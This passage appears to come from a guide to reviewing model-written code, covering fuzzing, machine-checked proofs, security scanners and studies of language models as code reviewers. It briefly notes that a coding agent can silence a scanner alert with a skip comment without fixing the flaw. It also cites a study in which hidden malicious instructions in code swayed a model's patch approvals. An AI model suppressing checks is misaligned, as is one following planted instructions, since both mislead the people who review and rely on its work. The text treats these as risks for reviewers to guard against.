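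Fuzzing needs no expected results. A fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs and looks for crashes or illegal use of memory. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new parts of the code and make small changes to them, which tests the program more deeply than purely random data would. Fuzzing works well for C and C++ libraries that read complicated files, where a crash may indicate a vulnerability.

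Ordinary fuzzing would miss the flaw in `open_safe`. When the function opens `/safedir-old/secrets`, it returns a file normally, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would not flag the call.

### Machine-checked proofs

Even a billion random tests leave most inputs untried, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and a person or model writes a proof that the code meets it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models well because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

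Models have greatly reduced the effort such proofs take. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work has historically taken years of expert effort. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

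A fuzz test is a small program that passes generated data to a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how researchers automatically converted libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications, which Claude then proved. A fuzzer can only show that a library survives the inputs it tries, whereas the proofs cover every input of up to 64 MB, of which there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million. While working on the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the XML library libexpat that let certain inputs write past the end of a memory buffer.

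According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They show that each program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't cover programs that call the library in other ways. They also don't show that the results are correct, so an image library that decoded every picture upside down could still meet the specification.

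Claude also proved a stronger statement about one piece of software, the zlib decompression code in the Linux kernel. OpenNET reports that the proof shows the code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Most code that an agent writes for a company has no such agreed definition of correct behaviour, only a request of a few sentences.

Someone therefore has to turn the request into a specification, and a mistake there undermines the whole proof. For `open_safe`, a model might propose this one:

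> Every path that the function opens begins with `/safedir`.

The original, flawed function meets this specification. The proof takes one step, because the function raises an error whenever the path doesn't begin with those characters. The checker would accept it, and the team could truthfully call the function formally verified, with both holes still in it. A better specification is:

> Every file that the function opens is inside `/safedir` after the system has followed all links.

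The flawed function fails this specification. But a function that refuses every request would satisfy it, so the specification must also require the function to open the files it should. The specification also depends on a model of the file system. If the model has no links, a proof can succeed for code that an attacker could get around with a link. If the model doesn't include changes between the check and the opening of the file, the proof doesn't rule out an attacker swapping in a link at that moment.

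The reviewer now reads the specification and its assumptions instead of the code. This can save a lot of work when the specification is much shorter than the program, and nobody needs to read the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote. Someone must still think of neighbouring directories and links.

Experience from mathematics suggests this check is necessary. In October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files for OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem claimed in the paper, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A proof checker can't detect this mistake because it has no access to what the author meant to prove.

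Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work on formal verification, describe in *The proof is in the spec* how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise some of the company's code and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say that it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time, adds in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that some useful properties can't be expressed in it. A correct design in TLA+ also doesn't guarantee that the code follows the design.

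### What to leave to tests and what to read

Tests can find some common faults in model-written code more reliably than others. The table assumes that the team runs its whole test suite and that the reviewer has checked the agent's edits to the suite.

| Fault | What tests can do | What a reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented library call | Expose it as soon as the line runs | Check lines that no test runs |
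| Missed edge case | Often find it with generated inputs | Decide what should happen on unusual input |
| Damage to code elsewhere | Find it if existing tests cover the affected behaviour | Look for callers without tests |
| Misread requirement | Find it only if the expected results are right | Compare the expected results with the request |
| Unsafe input handling | Block known attacks and expose some crashes | Think of attacks that the tests leave out |
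| Missing access check | Find it if a test makes the forbidden request | Decide who should have access |
| Weak cryptography | Almost nothing, because logins work normally | Know or look up which methods are safe |
| Malicious package | Almost nothing if the package works as expected | Check who publishes it |
| Poor structure | Nothing, if the program behaves correctly | Judge whether others can maintain it |

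Scanners can do some of the checking for unsafe input and weak cryptography. Reviewers can spend less time on the first two rows, because a program is better than a person at trying odd inputs, and more on expected results, permissions and untested code. When reviewers find a fault, they should ask for a test that fails because of it. Once someone has added the neighbouring-directory test for `open_safe`, later reviewers don't have to remember that flaw, even if an agent rewrites the function.

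## Using static analysis and security scanners

Static analysis examines a program's source code without running it. A security scanner is a static analysis tool with rules for finding vulnerabilities. It applies its rules to every line, however long the change, and it can flag MD5 for a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is weak. But scanners also miss many vulnerabilities. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) checked 1,080 pieces of model-written code by hand and found that one popular scanner had missed about two thirds of the vulnerable ones and another nearly half.

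### Pattern rules and data flow

The simplest rules match a pattern in the code, such as a call to MD5 or a database query built by joining pieces of text. Pattern rules are fast and work on incomplete code, but they can't show whether the text in a query came from an untrusted source or from the programmer.

Data-flow analysis follows a value through a program's assignments and function calls. Its rules list sources, where untrusted input enters, such as web forms, and sinks, where that input can do harm, such as database queries. The tool raises an alert if input from a source reaches a sink. The rules also list checks that make input safe, and the tool stops following a value once it has passed one.

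GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, supports this kind of analysis. The *CodeQL library for Python* supplies default sources and sinks for file paths and lets a team add its own. *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* describes the rule that uses these sources and sinks to find programs that open files at paths built from user input. GitHub rates the rule's precision as high.

Here is the flawed `/safedir` function again, with a web page that calls it:

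```python
def download(request):
    return open_safe(request.args["path"]).read()

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full)
```

A pattern rule that flags `open` whenever the path is not a fixed string would flag the last line. It would also flag the repaired function and most other programs that open files. A developer who has dismissed that alert many times will probably dismiss it here too.

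A data-flow tool follows the value from `request.args["path"]` into `open_safe`, through `abspath`, and to the `startswith` test. If the rule doesn't count this test as a check, the tool continues to `open` and raises an alert. If the rule does count it, the tool treats `full` as safe from then on and reports nothing, even though the check doesn't work and both holes remain open.

The tool can also report no flaw when someone scans `open_safe` without `download`, because the code then contains no source of untrusted input to trace. A scan of a short snippet from a chat assistant can therefore miss a flaw that a scan of the finished program would find.

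Firouzi and Ghafari found a similar failure in code that GPT-4o often presented as secure. The code was supposed to redirect visitors only to `example.com`. This version has the same kind of flaw:

```python
if re.match(r"https://example\.com", url):
    return redirect(url)
```

The address `https://example.com@evil.com` passes the test, but a browser treats everything between the slashes and the `@` as a user name and goes to `evil.com`. Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep, another widely used scanner, flagged the original code.

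### Accuracy on model-written code

In this study, GPT-4o answered 108 Python tasks ten times each, criticising and revising its own code. Each task targeted one common weakness. One reviewer checked every sample for its task's weakness, and a second independently checked one sample per task. They agreed almost every time and judged 39% of the samples vulnerable.

| Samples flagged by | Recall | Precision | Vulnerable samples missed | False alarms |
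|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | about 280 | about 70 |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | about 195 | about 205 |
| Both | 30% | 76% | about 295 | about 40 |
| Either | 58% | 51% | about 175 | about 240 |

The counts and the last row are rough calculations from the paper's percentages. They can't be exact because the paper's figures for how often each tool agreed with the reviewers aren't quite consistent with the recall and precision it reports.

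Semgrep rated 60% of the samples secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but only because its misses and false alarms happened to cancel out. Comparing only these totals would make Semgrep look nearly perfect. Studies that use a scanner to measure how often models write insecure code can go wrong in the same way.

A clean scan only modestly lowered the chance that a sample was vulnerable, from 39% before scanning to about 32% when CodeQL passed it and about 30% when Semgrep did. Adding CodeQL to Semgrep raised recall by only four percentage points, because CodeQL mostly found flaws that Semgrep also found.

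Precision would probably be lower in everyday work, because these tasks were designed to elicit flaws. If only 10% of samples were vulnerable and the tools behaved the same way, about 26% of the samples CodeQL flagged and about 16% of those Semgrep flagged would be vulnerable. But the reviewers looked for only one weakness in each sample, so some apparent false alarms may have been real flaws of another kind.

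In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) ran four scanners on 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C# from DevGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared publicly. The scanners raised 959 alerts, 679 of them from Flawfinder, a pattern-based tool for C and C++. The researchers then manually reviewed 114 of the flagged files, which had 141 alerts between them, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of the files.

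About 40% of the alerts the researchers reviewed were real. The figure for all 959 could be quite different, since they chose the files partly by whether several scanners had flagged the same line. They didn't review any unflagged files, so the study can't show how many vulnerabilities the scanners missed. The study is also limited as evidence about model-written code, because 25 of the 56 vulnerabilities were in code that users had pasted into the chat.

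Many of the false alarms came from rules that looked at too little of the code. Some scanners flagged `memcpy`, a C function that copies memory, even though the program had checked the size on an earlier line. Others flagged a call that only printed a fixed message.

The severity ratings were a poor guide to which alerts were real. Nineteen of the 56 confirmed vulnerabilities had the lowest rating, "note", so a team that hid notes would have missed about a third of them. The scanners' findings also overlapped much less than those of CodeQL and Semgrep did in the Python study. For 49 of the 56 vulnerabilities, only one of the four scanners raised an alert.

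### Scanning changes during review

Reviewers usually check changes to a large program, which gives a scanner more context than a snippet does. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) tested five free scanners on 815 human-written changes that had contributed to known vulnerabilities in 92 C and C++ projects. The researchers could identify at least one vulnerable function in 697 of the changes.

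Flawfinder, the best single tool by this measure, raised a warning in a vulnerable function for 52% of those 697 changes. At least one of the five tools did so for 78%. However, a warning in a vulnerable function may be about something other than the vulnerability. CodeQL raised such warnings for 46% of the changes but gave the right broad type of weakness for only 11%.

The researchers then examined 400 of the warnings in vulnerable functions by hand. Only 7% identified both the right line and the right problem. Another 17% had only the line or only the problem right, and 76% were unrelated to the vulnerability. Some of the 76% may have identified other real problems, but a reviewer who relied on the warnings would usually have looked for the wrong thing.

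Some of the missed flaws were simple. One was a loop without a length check, written in a slightly unusual way. In another, a program downloaded code without checking certificates properly. CodeQL had rules for this kind of mistake, but some of them looked for OpenSSL functions, and the program used Windows functions.

Warnings can still help a reviewer decide what to read first. Charoenwet and colleagues simulated a reviewer with time to read a quarter of the changed lines. Without ranking, the reviewer would read about 25% of the lines before reaching the first vulnerable function. Starting with the functions that had the most CodeQL warnings per line reduced this to about 22%. Ranking by severity generally helped less, and ranking by the number of Flawfinder warnings was worse than no ranking, because Flawfinder raised so many. The gains were small, and no people took part in the simulation.

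### What developers do with warnings

Many developers don't use a security scanner. Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, screened 1,003 developers and found that only 204 used one. Of those 204, 54% had not configured their tools and 59% used only one.

False alarms are one reason to ignore a scanner. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) asked 17 Microsoft developers to try a scanner called DeepVulGuard on their own projects. DeepVulGuard used a small model trained on CodeQL's alerts to find suspicious code, then GPT-4 to filter out false alarms. It had a precision of 80% and a recall of 32% on a standard collection of vulnerabilities.

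The tool did much worse on the developers' own code. They gave detailed feedback on 51 of the filtered alerts and considered only 18% useful. Another 51% were wrong because the tool lacked context, and 31% because it flagged harmless code as a vulnerability. In one case, it warned that an attacker could control a web address, but the developer knew the address came from an internal database. About 30% of participants said that frequent false alarms had made them lose trust in the tool.

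These figures depend on the developers' judgment, which could also be wrong. One participant agreed that an alert about an SSH key file described a real vulnerability, but dismissed it because anyone who could read the file would already have access to other passwords. Whether that decision is reasonable may depend on the server.

Fourteen of the 17 developers said the tool would be more useful if it ran in the background or when they built or committed code, because they didn't want to stop work to start a scan. *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (2022) cites earlier research in which developers fixed more warnings when they saw them during code review and automatic builds. The paper also recommends showing which warnings changed between versions, so that a new warning doesn't get lost among hundreds of old ones.

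Clearer reports help people fix what a scanner finds. In *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, Mamede, Campos and colleagues (2025) gave 25 people, mostly graduate students, three C programs of about 100 lines each. Each program used memory after it was no longer valid. Participants received a different kind of report with each program: CodeQL's, one from Amazon's AI assistant Amazon Q, or one from the researchers' own tool, SECGen. SECGen used GPT-4o to rewrite CodeQL's findings under fixed headings covering the problem, its location, why it mattered and how an attacker could use it. It also suggested a fix.

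Participants who fixed the flaw correctly took about two thirds as long with SECGen's reports as with CodeQL's. They didn't understand the vulnerability significantly better, so much of the time saved probably came from the suggested fix. Nobody wrote a correct fix with a report from Amazon Q, which had misidentified the flaw in two of the three programs. A wrong report may have misled participants even though they could read the code for themselves.

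The experiment compared different reports and had no group without a report, so it can't show whether a scanner helps a reviewer notice more flaws. Direct comparisons are scarce. Steenhoek and colleagues describe one by Fu and colleagues, in which six developers worked on a single bug. Diagnosing and repairing it took 10–15 minutes without an AI tool and 3–4 minutes with one. To measure the effect on review, researchers would need to give two groups the same changes, one with alerts and one without, and count how many flaws each group found, both among those the tool had flagged and among those it had missed. People with a scanner might find more of the flagged flaws and, if they trusted a clean result, fewer of the ones the tool had missed.

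### Scanning before a person reads

Scanners can finish before the reviewer starts. In the study by Charoenwet and colleagues, the average scan took between 20 seconds and 45 minutes, depending on the tool, and a change often waits longer than that for a reviewer. The first rules to run are those that need little context, such as those for passwords left in the code, broken cryptography and packages with known vulnerabilities. Data-flow rules for database queries, commands and file paths should also run, since people easily lose track of input that passes through several files.

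The reviewer should mainly see alerts that the change introduced. According to *Cyber-JEV* (2026), CodeQL can limit its alerts to lines that a pull request adds or modifies, and Semgrep can scan only the changed files. These limits reduce noise but can hide a real problem. Suppose an agent adds a web page that passes a visitor's input to an old function that opens a file. The dangerous line is in a file the agent never touched, so an alert on that line would not appear. Comparing full scans from before and after the change would reveal the new alert.

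*Static Security Vulnerability Scanning of Proprietary and Open-Source Software* (2025) recommends scanning the whole codebase again after every change, partly because a small edit can make previously unreachable code reachable. Updated rules may also find flaws that were already in the code.

For each alert, the reviewer should work out whether an outsider can control the value, whether every route to the dangerous line includes a check, and whether that check works. A reviewer who stops after the second step could easily dismiss an alert on the flawed `/safedir` function, because the function does contain a check. The third step is to test that check with the path `/safedir-old/secrets`. Even when an alert is wrong, the function around it may deserve a closer look, since most warnings in the vulnerable functions Charoenwet studied were about something other than the vulnerability.

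The reviewer then asks for a fix or records why the code can stay as it is. The reason should be specific enough for someone to check later, such as "this address comes from a table that only administrators can edit" rather than "false positive." The next reviewer can then see what would make the code unsafe. If customers are later allowed to edit that table, the team needs to reopen the alert.

It is usually safer to suppress one alert than a whole rule. If a project uses MD5 only to name temporary files, the team can turn off the MD5 rule for that folder and keep it everywhere else. Turning off a rule for the entire project makes sense when the rule assumes something that is never true there, or when the team has checked many of its alerts and found no real problems. Twenty false alarms in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because even if 14% of a rule's alerts were real, such a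 run would occur about 5% of the time. That risk may be acceptable for a rule about minor faults, but not for one about running commands.

An agent can also suppress an alert without fixing the flaw, for example by adding a comment that makes the scanner skip a line. Reviewers should treat new suppressions and changes to the scanner's settings with the same suspicion as edits to existing tests.

When a reviewer finds a flaw the scanner missed, the team can write a rule for it. In Semgrep, the pattern `$X.startswith("/safedir")` matches this call on any value, so it would flag the prefix mistake if an agent made it again. It would not flag `full[:8] == "/safedir"`, which makes the same mistake using a slice.

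### Flaws that no general rule describes

Scanners are weakest when a flaw depends on what the program is supposed to allow. In the study by Charoenwet and colleagues, 38 code changes contributed to access-control vulnerabilities, and only one of them received a warning of the matching type in a vulnerable function.

The earlier `update_profile` function, which updates whichever account is named in the submitted form, shows why. The same code would be correct on a page where administrators edit other people's profiles, so a general rule can't distinguish the safe use from the dangerous one, and someone has to decide who may edit which profile.

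Scanners also have difficulty finding mistakes in business logic, the rules of the organisation that uses the program. For example, the function `take_vacation` subtracts the requested days from an employee's balance, so an employee who requests minus five days gains five. Subtracting a number is normal, and in another program a negative number might be a legitimate correction. No scanner can find the mistake unless someone has given it the rule that a vacation must last more than zero days.

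A team can turn some of these decisions into custom scanner rules. For example, it could require every function that handles a web request to call `require_permission` and have the scanner flag any that doesn't. This rule would catch `update_profile` as written, but not a version that calls `require_permission("view_profile")` before changing the profile, so the reviewer still has to check that the code requires the right permission.

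## Using a model as a second reviewer

A language model can review code without a separate rule for each kind of flaw. It can compare a change with the request, and it may flag code that lets someone take a negative number of vacation days. In a 2026 test on open-source projects, the best model reported 72% of the known bugs in its top five comments. Models are much less reliable at confirming that code is correct. In another 2026 experiment, even the strictest setting accepted 45% of the faulty patches. A model's comments are therefore worth reading, but its approval is weak evidence that the code is correct.

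### What the model receives

The simplest model reviewer receives only the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. In the `find_user` example, the login check that the change broke is in another file, so the diff doesn't show the problem. A model with access to the whole repository can find that check by searching for every call to `find_user`. If it can also run code, it can try to sign in as a non-member.

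The extra context reduces false alarms as well as missed bugs. A model that sees only the diff may warn about a missing value that an earlier function has already checked for. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5 found many serious problems from the diff alone but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the repository and run code. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

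Models don't always make good use of these tools. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each change containing a bug that people had confirmed. The models spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code. The six strongest opened the faulty file in 96% of runs, commented on it in 80% and correctly identified the bug in 56%, so most of their misses came after they had opened the right file.

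Models missed some problems because they relied on the author's explanation of the code. In a change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition should do. The condition did something else, but every model endorsed it. Running the code can expose this kind of mistake. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code and reported that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

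### Finding bugs and approving changes

Claude Opus 5 did best in this test. Its top five comments included 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards, or 71.9% overall. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%.

The models' results were up to 25.5% lower on two large private codebases. Only 23% of the bugs in those codebases were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so a reviewer more often needed to know the rest of the system. The models also did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of edit.

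The test doesn't measure precision. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the researchers checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. The others could have been real bugs, matters of taste or false alarms.

Models do worse when they have to decide whether a change is correct. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 Django patches, at three effort settings. All the patches had passed the original SWE-bench tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests or a closer reading. The models could run code.

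| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the models rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. Suppose one in six incoming patches is wrong, about the rate Shen and colleagues count among passing Django patches. Out of 1,000 patches, models with these average rates would reject 69 wrong ones and 71 correct ones, and approve 98 wrong ones and 762 correct ones. An approved patch would still have an 11% chance of being wrong, compared with 17% before review.

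The models may have done somewhat better than this. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, so accepting them could have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work on Trust My Bot, a tool that uses a model to review every change, so they had no obvious reason to want the models to do badly.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports even weaker performance. Ten current models reviewed pairs of programs that the same model had written for the same request, one correct and one wrong. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, but only 53% of their verdicts were right, compared with about 50% for guessing. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

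The two kinds of result are compatible. In the test by Yang and colleagues, a model gets credit for naming the bug anywhere in its top five comments, even if the other four are wrong. To give a verdict, it must decide whether any of the possible bugs it found is serious enough to reject the code. Cuadron and Gupta's bugs were also probably harder to find than average, because they were mistakes that coding agents had made and then failed to notice. Nobody gave human reviewers the same programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do better. It is still a good reason not to use GitHub's new setting, which lets a model's approval count as one of the approvals a team requires.

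### What happens when people see a model's review

The best experiment on people working with a model reviewer is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4. It recorded more than 50 hours of reviewing by 29 professionals, who had 11 years' programming experience on average. They reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. About 70% of the problems concerned structure or documentation, and the rest concerned how the program behaved.

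Each reviewer worked under up to three conditions. In one, they reviewed the code alone. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this review themselves but said a model had produced it, to see how people would use a perfect tool. The analysis covers 24 reviews per condition.

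| | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With GPT-4's help, people reported more problems but found no more of the planted ones. Two other developers rated the severity of each problem, and the extra ones that GPT-4 contributed were mostly minor. One was a suggestion to add comments to code that was already clear. GPT-4 missed some serious bugs, including one in a program that converts numbers. In simplified form, and in Python, it was:

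```python
if target == "hexadecimal":
    return to_base(number, 8)
```

Hexadecimal is base 16, so every number above seven comes out wrong.

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the people who started from them kept 89% of what GPT-4 reported but added very little. If they had searched as well as the people working alone, and GPT-4's findings had been independent of theirs, the two together would have found about 71%. Some overlap is normal because both find the easy problems, but the reviewers with GPT-4 also concentrated on the lines it had flagged, an effect known as anchoring. Their comments covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the people working alone.

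The assisted reviews took longer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even the complete review saved no time, because people still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

GPT-4 is now very old, and it was given a single sentence asking for a detailed review. A current model would probably report more of the serious bugs, and the third condition suggests that people would keep them. The finding that assistance doesn't uncover more serious bugs may therefore be out of date. Better models don't necessarily remove anchoring, though, and a more reliable tool could make people even less inclined to search elsewhere. The experiment needs repeating with a current model. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still listed over-reliance on automation among the questions that need controlled studies.

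### When a comment is worth showing

Because people have to check every comment, a tool that reports every suspicion can cost more time than it saves. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the benefit of showing a finding against its costs:

```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
        − cost of checking the finding
        − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking the model's comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten through distraction and lost trust. The comment is then worth showing if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. For a vulnerability that would take ten hours to clean up, a 2.5% chance is enough. A comment about a spelling mistake that would take four minutes to deal with later isn't worth showing even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes five.

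OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers will stop using a noisy tool. The right balance may be different when an agent handles the comments. Cuadron and Gupta told two OpenAI models that some of their correct work had failed, and about 98% of the unnecessary repair attempts left the code working, but false alarms still added up over a long series of tasks.

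### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company and every pull request inside it. It commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. The author changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

A code change is weak evidence that a comment was right. The author may make a harmless edit to satisfy the tool, or ask an agent to deal with all the comments without reading them. OpenAI's developers often made these changes with help from Codex. The edit could even introduce a bug. An author may also leave a real bug for later, so a comment that leads to no change isn't necessarily wrong. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that comments on Codex's code were less accurate, or that people were less willing to revise code they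 hadn't written. Neither figure measures how many bugs the reviewer missed in the 64% of Codex's pull requests where it made no comment.

For a more direct test, OpenAI gave the reviewer code from the company's own codebase that contained known bugs. The reviewer caught a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as it was given less time to reason. An earlier model reviewer had found the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test leaves out any that the earlier model missed. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that model-written code may be harder to check. It is also possible that Codex and its reviewer overlook the same things because they are the same underlying model.

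OpenAI also reports that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, but gives no figures. The company is describing its own product, though it warns that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Results at other companies

Earlier tools often added work. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied 4,335 pull requests at the appliance maker Beko, including 1,568 from the period after the company introduced a reviewer based on GPT-4. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although it fell by half in one of the three projects. People wrote roughly as many comments as before.

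Developers marked 74% of the tool's comments as "resolved", which was supposed to mean they had made the suggested change. They had to choose a label before merging, so some may have clicked "resolved" just to be able to merge. The researchers counted only 88 code updates between the tool's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after it. One update can address several comments, but these counts are some reason to doubt the 74%.

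At Ericsson, nine expert developers used a model reviewer for 15 days, and four of them said it saved time, according to *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025). Others complained of factual errors and comments about irrelevant parts of the code.

Better models haven't clearly relieved the pressure on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. People with the most to review may be more likely to use AI, so the survey doesn't prove that the tools fail to help.

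There is better evidence that strong models can find serious flaws in code that people have already checked. Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs in the after-merge group, all of which the original reviewers had missed. In the formal verification project described earlier, Claude also found bugs in open-source libraries that fuzzing had missed. These results don't show what share of vulnerabilities a model finds, because the 64% covers bugs of every kind and nobody knows how many flaws remain in the libraries.

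### Whether a person still adds anything

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would find 82.1% of the bugs in their collection, compared with 71.9% for the model alone. The combined figure depends on the mix of bugs in the collection. Reviewers had caught half of them before the merge, so people score 50% by design, and the model adds 64.2% of the other half, or 32.1 points. The calculation also assumes that people would have found the same bugs after seeing the model's review, which the experiment with GPT-4 gives reason to doubt.

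Opus 5 left about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers found out of its top five comments, so people still find bugs that a very strong model misses. People were also better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the models did better on severe bugs and reliability problems. A person can also filter out false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that in OpenAI's earlier work with critic models, a person and a model together invented fewer bugs than the model alone.

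The argument for leaving people out is that their advantage is shrinking. The best model's score rose by 24 percentage points in about five months, and a $3 review costs far less than an hour of a developer's time. For a small change that would do little damage if it failed, the extra recall from a person may not be worth the delay. Yang and colleagues would allow fully automatic merging only in such cases. People probably add most on large private systems, where the models did worst and where an experienced reviewer may know how distant parts of the code depend on each other. Reviewing is also one way developers learn these dependencies. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* worry that automating review will leave fewer people able to do it.

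### When the same model writes and reviews

Models judge their own code more generously in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write patches for SWE-bench and rate their correctness. In a new conversation, the models rated a patch that passed the tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated the patch in a follow-up message and 89% when they rated it in the same response as the patch.

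The inflated ratings went mostly to incorrect patches. In one security test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch influenced by malicious instructions hidden in the code. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, so the main remedy is to start the review in a new conversation.

A model has the same knowledge in a new conversation, so if it misread the request for `tuple_to_int` the first time, it may misread it the same way again. A different model might not make the same mistake, but it also has to be good enough at reviewing code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming puzzles and then review and correct each other's answers without running them.

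| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 improved its own answers but made Claude's worse, breaking 13 correct programs and fixing three. Claude helped GPT-5.5 most, perhaps partly because Claude could replace a bad answer with its own solution. Letting the reviewer comment on the code but not edit it would prevent some of these errors, since someone could test each objection before changing the code.

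Combining reviews from different models may work better than relying on one model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. Song also worked alone and could not verify all the records from Claude's reviews, so the evidence for mixing models is tentative.

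### Who should read first

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before seeing the model's comments. This keeps their search independent, but they will spend time writing up bugs that the model has already found. However, in an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, existing comments helped people find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

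A compromise is to have the model review the change before any person sees it. The agent fixes what it can, and the tests run again. A person then reads the corrected change and writes down any concerns before seeing the model's comments. Nobody has tested this order. It should remove many of the easy bugs without steering the reader towards particular lines, although people may still read less carefully if they know a model has already reviewed the code.

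The model should get the original request and the repository. It should first review the change without the agent's description, which misled every model in the Selenium case. In the `find_user` example, a model given only a description about missing profiles may comment only on the profile page. A person who reads that comment first is likely to start with that page too, and may never open the file with the login check.

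## Measuring reviewers with planted bugs

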